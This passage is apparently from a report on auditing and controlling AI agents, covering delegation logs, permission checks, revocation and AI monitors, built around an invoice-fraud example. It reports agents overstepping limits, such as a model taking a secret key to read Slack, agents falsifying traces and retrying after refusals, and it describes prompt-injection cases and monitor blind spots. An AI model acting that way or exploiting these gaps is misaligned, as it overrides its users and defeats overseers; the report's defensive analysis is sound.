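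To keep that chain, each company's record must link to the previous one. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the payment company's entry names the agent that made the request, states the authority it delegated, and includes the hash of the matching entry in the invoice company's log. A signed token from the invoice company shows that it delegated the task. An auditor can start from the bank transfer, find the payment company's entry, follow its hash to the invoice agent's entry, and then reach Keller.

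The stated authority matters because it should shrink with each step. Keller might be allowed to pay any supplier up to 10,000 euros, the invoice agent up to 5,000 euros, and the payment company's agent only this one transfer. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as what every party in the chain was entitled to do, minus any permission that has expired. If the whole chain is on record, an auditor can see at which step someone exceeded their authority.

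Without logged links between sessions, timing is a poor way to tell which ones are related. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which an agent read a file that an earlier session had changed. Linking sessions less than ten minutes apart identified only six of these pairs. The median gap between the change and the later reading was 8.8 days.

The scheme works only if every company in the chain keeps compatible records and is willing to show them. If the invoice company refuses, the hash in the payment company's log proves that an entry exists but not what it contains. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict from several partial logs as an unsolved problem. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), an early draft by Kuehlewind, Birkholz and others, proposes that each party create its own records and pass along enough context to connect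 them.

An auditor needs a record of what the agent read as well as who delegated the task, because a complete delegation chain does not settle who is to blame. The chain leads back to Keller, who gave an ordinary instruction, but the new account number came from a line in the invoice.

### Personal data and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to audit is also worth stealing. The invoice log would contain bank details, employees' names and the prices a company pays its suppliers. Traces can also reveal how a developer has built its agent. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of their 102,233 raw records, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Almost all of these strings were in the agent's messages or its tool-call parameters, since agents repeat secrets they have seen and put them into commands.

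One response is to redact data before storing it. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype keeps only the fields on an approved list, hashes file names, and is designed to replace anything that resembles a credential. The resulting log was a fifth of the original size and contained no credential matches. It also contained no prompts, commands or file contents, so an auditor could see that the agent had run a test but not what it had changed. Such redaction can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if the filter removes account numbers, an auditor can't check whether a payment went to the right place.

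Hashing individual values is a compromise. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format that stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs in place of raw personal data. An auditor who already knows the supplier's account number could hash it and check whether the result matches the log. With a plain hash, a thief with a list of likely account numbers could do the same, so the company would have to add a secret value to the number before hashing it.

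A system that removes something can leave evidence of the removal. NovaFabric attaches a signed statement that it has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. After repairs to its rules, the system removed all 14 types of credential that Seyedkazemi Ardebili had planted and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

Another reply is to delete records after a limited time. Removing an entry would break a hash chain, so Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents, store them separately and chain only their hashes. Destroying the key then makes the contents unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. They do not claim that this satisfies EU data protection law.

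Deleting transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's April intrusion before anyone looked for it. Apart from any legal minimum, a sensible retention period is longer than an operator might take to notice a problem, which in 2026 was sometimes three months.

A third approach keeps the full record but controls who can open it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and leave basic details such as the time and tool readable. An auditor who wants to examine three events out of a thousand can use those details to pick them and receive three keys. This works as long as the company cooperates, but a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it.

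Staged access seems the best of these options for actions with serious consequences, because redacted or deleted data cannot be recovered if an investigator later needs it. The company must still store sensitive material securely, and credentials should not be logged under any scheme. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

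### Which formats vendors share

Vendors largely agree on how to describe a call to a model or a tool. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing products, including LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog, and of services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both groups had largely converged on the generative AI conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Khan and Kumar K S list these conventions as still in development.

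The agreement does not extend to protecting logs from tampering. None of the eleven products offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored traces, and none of the three cloud companies signed or chained the records of individual model calls. Amazon's CloudTrail came closest. It signs summaries of its log files, but those files record requests to Amazon's services, not the content of an agent's prompts and responses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili was arguing for a rival system, and a review of documentation could miss unpublished features, but Nian and colleagues also found integrity protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

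The transcripts that coding agents save on a user's computer are even less uniform. Khan and Kumar K S report that each vendor uses its own format and changes it without notice. Their prototype can read only Copilot transcripts.

Hash chains make such differences a bigger problem, because two programs that write the same record with its fields in a different order will compute different hashes. An outside auditor therefore needs to know exactly how the vendor arranged the data. Developers have submitted at least seven overlapping proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif's format defines mandatory fields, a hash chain and optional signatures. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a whole session as a signed archive that includes a program to verify it. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) specifies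 a package of records for regulators to inspect.

None of these is a standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after about six months unless its author renews it. The delegation architecture, the Governance Audit Record and Hood's draft all date from May 2026 and were due to expire on 19, 24 and 27 November respectively. Sharif's August revision runs until February 2027. For now, a company can describe its agents' calls in OpenTelemetry's terms, but it has to choose its own way of recording delegation and proving that nobody has altered the log. An outside auditor therefore has to learn each company's method.

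## How can permissions limit an agent before it acts?

To stop the invoice agent's payment before it happens, a company could start with the software it already uses to control who may do what. Companies built such software for employees, who are registered on their first day, and for fixed services, such as a payroll program that makes the same few requests every month.

### Why staff access systems fit agents badly

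*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) gives three reasons why an agent is like neither. An agent may exist for only one task, so a control that waits for a person to register the agent will either delay the work or get skipped. A model chooses the agent's actions as it runs, so nobody can list them in advance by reading the code. And anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, so a company may not know how many it has.

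Companies often let an agent use an employee's login as a shortcut. If the invoice agent used Keller's, every later log would show Keller making the payment. A service account avoids that, but it identifies only the program making the request. A network filter can let the agent reach the bank, but it can't distinguish a proper payment from an improper one, because the difference is in the amount and the account number. Some companies put the checks inside the agent's program, where the team that builds the agent can change or remove them.

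None of these controls covers unregistered agents, which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call "shadow agents" in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. These agents often use a shared key or access that an employee granted, so the systems they contact may receive only a generic key. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy paperwork leads to more shadow agents, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it.

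### A permission check, step by step

A policy engine is a program that tests a request against written rules and returns a decision. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent must ask the engine before it acts. A similar check on the invoice payment would run like this:

1. When the agent starts, a helper program beside it obtains a credential, which is data that proves an identity or a right. The platform issues the credential based on facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running. The credential expires within minutes.
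2. The model asks to pay 4,800 euros to the account ending 7731.
3. The harness sends the request to the policy engine over a connection secured with the credential. The engine takes the agent's identity from the connection, because an agent could write any name in the request itself.
4. The engine checks whether anyone has ordered this agent to stop. It then tests the action (a bank transfer), the parameters (the amount and the account) and the context (who delegated the task, and how long the account has been on file).
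5. The engine allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person, and stores the decision in the audit record.

Suppose the company's rule is to refuse any payment to an account added within the past 30 days unless a person has approved that payment. The company also limits the agent to 5,000 euros per payment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then permissions, and sending whatever remains to a person. In that order, the rules would give these results:

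| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 6,200 euros to the account ending 0264, on file since 2023 | Refuse | The amount exceeds the limit |
| Pay 4,800 euros to the same account | Allow | The account is old and the amount is within the limit |
| Pay 4,800 euros to the account ending 7731, not on file | Hold for a person | The account has no history |
| Add the account ending 7731 to the database, then pay it | Hold the payment for a person | The account is minutes old |
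| Overwrite the number in the 2023 entry with the new one, then pay it | Allow, wrongly | The entry still has its 2023 date |
| Pay an account that a forged invoice introduced 31 days ago | Allow, wrongly | The waiting period is over |

The overwritten entry gets through because the rule checks the age of the entry, not the age of the account number in it. The company could fix this by recording when each account number was entered, in a field the agent cannot edit. The 31-day case is harder to fix, because any fixed waiting period lets through a fraud that nobody notices before it ends.

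If an agent attempts a type of action that no rule mentions, Oswal and Cadeddu's engine refuses it and lists it for a person, who can then write a rule. The list includes the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store.

### Keeping the agent's authority small

Least privilege means giving an agent only the authority its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at several levels. The invoice agent should have tools only for invoices, suppliers and payments. It should not be able to use the payment tool when its task is only to summarise invoices. Each payment should have limits on the amount and the recipient. A database query should return only one supplier's details. If the invoice agent starts another agent, that agent should receive less authority than the invoice agent has.

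Credentials that expire within minutes limit how long an agent, or anyone who steals a copy, can use them, whereas a fixed key works until somebody cancels it. The OpenAI agents that read 956 stored secrets in July would have gained much less if those secrets had already expired. Surapani and colleagues would go further and grant permission to act only when the agent requests a specific action and passes the check.

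Delegated authority is authority that one party passes to another, as when Keller tells the agent to pay invoice 2071. Common access systems define it too broadly. OAuth, the standard many websites use to let one service act for a user in another, grants permissions such as "send email" without specifying the recipient or purpose. Newer extensions can include the details of a single transaction, but someone still has to translate Keller's instruction into those details.

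A sub-agent with too much authority can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own valid authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and text in one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. If the finance agent had received only permission to read, the payment would have failed however persuasive the text was.

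### Two five-part designs

Permission checks need other controls alongside them, and two papers from 2026 each propose a set of five controls. Oswal and Cadeddu organise theirs by the questions a company must answer: which agents exist (discovery), which one is making a request (identity), whether it may act (governance), what happened (attestation) and what the agent is made of (supply chain). The last question matters because an attacker who changes a tool's description can change an agent's behaviour without touching its code or credentials.

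Tallam organises the controls by where they operate. A "reasoning plane" makes one decision based on the agent's plan, its chain of delegation and its earlier actions. Four other planes then enforce that decision through the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls. To hold a payment, the network could block the connection to the bank while the identity system withholds the payment credential. Tallam argues for a single decision because four separate systems, each with partial information, could all approve an action that the full chain of delegation does not permit.

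The designs are useful as checklists, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Tallam built and tested only the core of the policy engine. Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes for their system, which their employer, Aurite AI, is running in a few private pilots. Their code for finding unregistered agents is written but never runs, and their supply-chain checks are not yet part of the permission check. They also acknowledge that a component meant to verify records verified none for 50 days while its status showed as ready.

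They concede that a company can use simpler checks inside the agent's program if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. The invoice agent might meet the first condition, but it would not meet the second if auditors examine the company's payments.

### How much delay the checks add

Published delays for permission checks range from millionths of a second to half a second, mainly because the tests timed different things. Tallam timed only the policy decision. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports times for checks on tools running on the same machine, with and without a language model among the checkers. Nian and colleagues report the full round-trip time for Aegis, including the network request. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) gives the time from the agent's request to the stored record. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden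 Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for a check that also traces where a file's contents came from.

| Source | Test conditions | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Policy decision alone | Under 0.01 ms |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Fixed rules, local tools, 8-core machine | Under 1 ms |
| Nian and colleagues | 1,000 consecutive calls | Median 8.3 ms; 1% took over 23.1 ms |
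| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 10,000 simulated traces | Median 12.4 ms; 5% took over 21.7 ms |
| Hossain and colleagues | Fixed rules plus the history of each file, small server | Median 24 ms |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Extra check by a language model | 150–500 ms |

Laboratory timings can be too low. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that the same kind of system took about 0.05 milliseconds to write the audit record in a test program, which kept everything in memory, and 6.3 milliseconds in a real product, which used a database. Even so, the checks took well under 0.2% of the product's total running time. At Aegis's median check time, a turn with 300 tool calls would spend about 2.5 seconds on checks.

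Delay is therefore a weak objection to checks based on fixed rules, and reliability is a more serious one. If the policy engine fails, a secure system has to refuse every request, so every agent that depends on the engine stops working. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this tradeoff. They report that the biggest obstacle to adoption has been the helper program that every agent needs for its credentials.

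### What written rules miss

In Tallam's example, a company requires approval for external email, but an agent may find another way to produce the same effect without triggering an approval request, because the rule covers only email. The invoice company would have the same problem if its rule covered only bank transfers and the agent could also pay by card. Tallam proposes attaching the approval to the underlying power, in this case moving money out of the company, so that it applies whichever tool the agent uses.

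A run of ordinary transfers can add up to a forbidden result, like the edited supplier entry followed by a payment. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to one destination, a known pattern of fraud in which someone splits a sum to stay below a reporting threshold. Many policy engines judge each request without memory of earlier ones, so they would allow all five. Marín and Chaudhary propose statistical checks on an agent's history but have not yet tested them on real agents.

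Hossain and colleagues tested a check that tracks data across an agent's steps. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Their software detects the problem by recording which data went into each file. It labels any file that draws on the raw rows, and every later copy keeps the label.

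In tests on prepared cases, the software caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of those steps. When it could block actions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. These results are good, but the agents ran on two small models and the attacks came from only 24 templates. When attacks were designed to evade the software, it caught 60 of 80. It also needs complete records of what the agent did, so an action outside the recorded tools could break the chain of labels.

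### Do people read what they approve?

Permission rules often leave the decision to a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, finds that commercial agents rely heavily on human approval and often offer only an AI reviewer as an alternative. The known danger is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

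The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

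The decline fits approval fatigue, but differences between testers could explain part of it, because different testers saw the command at different points. Most testers approved the command even early on, before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an AI model that screens commands. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

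Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. Their settings are better evidence, since by June 2026 about 48% of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically.

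People also approve unsafe actions because the prompt doesn't give them enough information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When it combined the same facts into one statement of the likely result, they approved 24.2%, though the further drop could be due to chance. Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the volunteers' mistakes with the ordinary prompt came largely from missing information.

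The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the better, fuller ones, so a company can't use the fuller prompts for every call. Users could instead approve a whole plan rather than each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. However, a plan with the step "pay invoice 2071" would still not show the new account number.

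Rules that users write in advance help less than one might expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote 140 rules. Only 26 settled a decision beforehand, and the rest told the agent to ask. Agents with these rules took 148 actions that exceeded their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

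For the invoice company, it makes sense to ask for approval only on new accounts, with both account numbers on the screen. An employee who sees three such requests a month is more likely to read them than one who approves every payment. The company should also be wary of removing an approval step because people always approve the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust.

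### What a stop command must reach

Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. A company might revoke an agent's authority because someone has stolen a credential, the agent's model has changed, or a monitor has detected a prompt injection. Revoking an agent's authority is harder than closing an employee's account because the agent's work can continue after the agent has stopped.

Suppose Ortiz orders the invoice agent to stop at 11:00. By then the agent has a login for the supplier database and a token for the bank. It has also passed one transfer to a payment company's agent and scheduled another for the next morning. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the obvious measures are not enough:

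- Closing the agent's program leaves the scheduled payment in place.
- Cancelling the task sends the payment company's agent a request to stop. Two widely used agent protocols, MCP and A2A, don't guarantee that the work has ended when the other side acknowledges the request.
- Revoking the bank token does not necessarily cancel other credentials that the agent obtained with it, or a payment that the bank has already accepted.

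A stop command has to reach all of an agent's credentials, every other agent it started, and every queued message, timer and reservation. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) examined the gap between what stop controls in agent software are supposed to do and what they enforce. According to Zhu and Wang, tests of such controls have found tasks that kept running after they were cancelled or after their time limit.

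A policy engine that checks for a stop order on every request, as Oswal and Cadeddu's does, blocks the next action that passes through it. Services that accept the agent's credential without consulting the engine will continue to accept it until it expires or they learn of the revocation. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking authority across several organisations, gives a formula for how many actions could still get through:

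n = v × (T + d)

Here v is the number of actions per second, T is the credential's lifetime in seconds, and d is the number of seconds the revocation takes to reach the service. If an agent makes two calls a second with a five-minute credential and the revocation takes ten seconds to arrive, the agent could make 620 more calls. With a 30-second credential, it could make 80.

One way to control sub-agents is to make their credentials depend on the parent agent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related design in which a sub-agent's credentials lapse unless its parent keeps proving that it is still running. The credentials lapse even if a stop message never reaches the sub-agent, but a network fault could also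 halt legitimate work.

Zhu and Wang's own method adds a barrier at each outside service. The company first stops issuing new authority under Keller's instruction. Each service then refuses any further action based on the old authority and reports what it accepted before the barrier took effect. The payment company's agent can keep working for other customers because the barrier applies only to authority that came from Keller. In their tests, which used no real outside services, an action the agent had already scheduled went through in all three runs that had no barrier. The action failed in both ordinary runs with a barrier, and after a restart.

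The method gives one of three results: stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. It does not reverse payments that a service accepted before its barrier was in place. It also needs every service involved to cooperate. If the bank provides no way to block or look up the payment scheduled for the next morning, the result remains indeterminate, and someone at the company has to phone the bank before the payment goes out.

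## How well can a monitor judge actions as they happen?

The invoice company's rules would let the agent overwrite a supplier's old account number and then pay the new account. An AI model reading the agent's trace could detect that the new number came from a line in an invoice. But a model costs more per action than a fixed rule, and it misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones.

A monitor's true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Its false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flagged everything would reach 100% on both, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

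### Fixed rules first, then an AI model

To reduce the cost, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a monitor with two stages. Fixed rules read every action the agent is about to take, and an AI model reads only the actions that the rules select. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks to pay 4,800 euros to the account ending 7731. The system copies the request to a log that the agent cannot change.
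2. The fixed rules test the request. Some look at the pending action alone, for example whether it is a bank transfer. Others look for a sequence, such as a change to a supplier's details followed by a payment to that supplier.
3. If no rule matches, the payment goes ahead. If one does, the AI model receives the agent's task, its most recent records and a description of the rule.
4. The model returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, and cites the records that support it.
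5. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. The monitor then blocks the payment, stops the agent and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

The model reads the agent's own commands, messages and reasoning in full, but only a shortened version of ordinary tool output such as web pages. This saves money, but the shortening could remove the notice about the supplier's new bank, which is also tool output.

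Zhang and colleagues did not write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. Over five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the Anthropic model that also judged the selected actions, revised the rules and the instructions for judging, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

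J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, C is the number of tokens the monitor uses per run, and C₀ is the number the first version used. After the fifth round, the monitor detected 95% of harmful runs in the tuning data, raised false alarms on 7.5% of harmless ones and used 46% as many tokens as the first version. Its score was 0.95 − 0.075 − (0.1 × 0.46), or about 0.83, up from 0.33.

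The formula gives equal weight to one percentage point of false alarms and one point of missed harm. That is reasonable for the tuning data, where half the runs were harmful. A company whose agents almost never do harm would need to give false alarms far more weight.

### What the two-stage monitor caught and missed

In the test, Zhang and colleagues replayed 149 recorded runs, 81 harmful and 68 harmless, from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks in which some simulated colleagues press the agent to do something unsafe. The runs came from tasks that had not been used for tuning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 again judged the actions.

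| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AI checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Two stages, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Two stages, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned monitor cut token use by 69% and missed 22 harmful runs, compared with 15 when the model read everything. Before tuning, the monitor read almost three times as many actions but caught about half as much harm. Good rules and instructions evidently mattered more than how many actions the model read.

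The false alarm rate is much less certain than the saving. It is based on four false alarms in 68 harmless runs. The same monitor wrongly flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%) in a separate set that the researchers used to check the tuning. They say this set happened to include harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious, but a company's own work might too.

The detection rate also includes cases where Anthropic's safety filters blocked the model from reading a trace, usually because the trace contained harmful material. The researchers counted each block as a detection. Of the 59 harmful runs the tuned monitor caught, 14 were counted only because of a block. Without those, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filter blocked a task that asked for screenshots taken "silently" every few seconds, but allowed it once the researchers removed that word. Stopping an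 action when the monitor cannot read it is a safe default, but a block triggered by one word does not reflect a judgment about the agent's conduct.

The full check caught ten harmful runs that the tuned monitor missed. In five of them, the rules never selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded as element numbers without the button text, so no rule could detect what the agent had clicked. Better logging could fix that. In the other five runs, the model read the relevant action but judged it too mildly.

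Several conditions made the test easier than real use. The researchers kept only runs on which an automatic checker and an AI judge agreed, which removed many of the doubtful cases. They assumed that agents cannot falsify their traces, although some of OpenAI's agents did so in July. The recorded agents also ran on models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are much older than the model that judged them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor's accuracy at noticing that an agent was pursuing a second task depended on how strong the monitor's model was relative to the agent's. A company that uses a weak monitor to save money may therefore lose accuracy each time it upgrades its agents.

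Token use remains a serious constraint even with two stages. At the rates in the table, reading a million actions would take about 5.9 billion tokens, and the tuned monitor would still use about 1.8 billion. Zhang and colleagues measured tokens but not time, so their results don't show how long an agent would wait for a verdict.

### A thousand false alarms a day

More than half of the test runs were harmful, but in ordinary use almost none would be. Even with a false alarm rate that looks small, false alarms can then create far more work than harmful runs do.

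Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is much better than the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, although theirs are for whole runs. If N is the number of actions and H the number of harmful ones, then:

alerts = H × TPR + (N − H) × FPR

Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 112 will be for a harmful action. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the reviews will take about 84 hours a day, which is the work of ten or eleven people working eight-hour days.

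| Monitor | Harmful actions found | False alarms | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| 100% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 84 hours |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 9 hours |
| 90% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 1.6 hours |

Perfect detection would catch one more harmful action and leave the workload unchanged. Cutting false alarms by 90% would save 75 hours a day. A company choosing between two monitors should therefore first compare how often each raises false alarms on the company's own harmless traffic. It has plenty of that traffic but may have almost no examples of harm to test on.

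The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise real alerts. A person working through 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift would see a real one less than once a day on average. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them, which suggests that reviewers might miss real alerts too. If they dismissed half of them, the company would catch four or five harmful actions a day instead of nine.

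Another AI check could reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the real ones, reviewers would see about 108 alerts, eight of them real, and finish in nine hours. The gain depends on the extra check making different mistakes from the original monitor, which is doubtful when two similar models read the same trace.

Published results for whole runs are similar. If a company had 10,000 runs a day, ten of them harmful, Zhang and colleagues' tuned monitor would catch about seven of the harmful runs and raise about 590 false alarms. At the 24.2% false-alarm rate from their other data, it would raise over 2,400.

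### Which actions can wait for a person

A monitor can hold a suspect action until someone reviews it, or let it go ahead and flag it for later review. Holding prevents harm, but every false alarm then stops legitimate work.

If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action gives a turn with 300 tool calls about a 26% chance of at least one false stop. An agent that halts in one of every four long tasks to wait for a reviewer with dozens of alerts in the queue is not much use. If the company held every flagged action, someone would soon switch the monitor off.

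The monitor could hold only the flagged actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic judged 0.8% of its customers' tool calls to be irreversible, which would be 8,000 of the million actions. At the same false alarm rate, the monitor would wrongly hold eight of them a day. Even if all ten harmful actions were in this group, reviewers would have 17 alerts and finish in under an hour and a half. Irreversible actions probably look more suspicious than most, so the false alarm rate might be higher. At 1%, one person could still do the review in about seven and a half hours.

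The other 990 or so false alarms would concern actions the company can reverse. It could let those actions proceed and have an AI model sort the flags, with a person reading the most serious ones the same day. The invoice company would then hold a suspicious payment but only flag a suspicious edit to the supplier database, as long as it also held any payment that relies on the edited entry.

Blocking an action is useful only if the agent accepts the decision. OpenAI tested what its models do after auto-review, the checker in Codex, refuses a command. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by attempting something very similar. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released on 3 September 2026, never did so in that test. A company should treat repeated attempts after a refusal as a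 strong warning sign, and a fixed rule can count them with little computation.

### What OpenAI reports about its own monitoring

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Codex and many of its large training runs. It now monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, including tests and training. The monitor alerts people who can stop the work and pages the security team in the most urgent cases. This closes the coverage gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed, at least for Astra.

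OpenAI has extended a similar system to customers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the system as covering all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". However, OpenAI does not apply it to one of its older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In a second interface, some requests have no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check each one and alert the customer but cannot connect them into one trace or pause the conversation automatically.

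The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not make each action wait for its judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. In the invoice example, the agent could send the money before the monitor ended the conversation, so the payment would still need a permission check.

When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and decide whether to continue. Tasks that reach the model through other interfaces stop without this review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Passing the review to users spares OpenAI much of the work of handling false alarms. It helps that users know what they asked for, but they approve 97% of permission prompts.

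OpenAI has published figures on how many alerts a simulation produced. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded the endings from 0 to 4, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

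| Grade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or above | 34 tasks (0.063%) | 73 tasks (0.135%) |
| 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |

In one of Astra's grade 3 cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, without asking.

A person who spent five minutes on each flag could review Astra's 34 serious ones in under three hours, but the roughly 7,400 milder ones would take more than 600 hours. Any monitor that produces flags in these proportions has to grade them by severity, and a grading mistake can hide a serious case among thousands of trivial ones.

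The simulation is fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the genuine run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But a flag is only the monitor's judgment that a violation occurred, and the flag counts leave out any violations it missed. The counts are evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they don't measure the monitor's detection rate or false alarm rate.

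Customers who have opted out of data retention keep that protection, so OpenAI cannot always give them a detailed explanation of why it stopped a conversation.

An AI monitor also needs checking, which Marín and Chaudhary call the problem of "governing the governor". METR found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a stress test dated 22 October 2026.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's monitor reads this text together with the agent's actions.

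The reasoning helps because the same action can have different explanations. If the invoice agent pays the new account, the list of tool calls looks identical whether the agent overlooked the mismatch with the supplier database or noticed it and paid anyway to finish the task. A line such as "the accounts differ, but asking would delay the payment" would show that the agent had noticed, and it would appear before the money moved. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety test, where its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

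OpenAI measured how much it helps a monitor to read a model's reasoning. It showed the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything from the same run, then asked it a question about what the model had done and compared the answer with the known truth. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. For highly destructive behaviour, though, OpenAI found that the actions alone usually give enough evidence.

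Written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's reasoning reveals about its conduct, compared with earlier models. The main cause is that Astra's reasoning is shorter, more often empty, and more often missing the facts a monitor needs. When Astra reasons at length, most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol disappears, though not in every test. A monitor that reads everything also does worse on Astra than on Sol in most of these comparisons.

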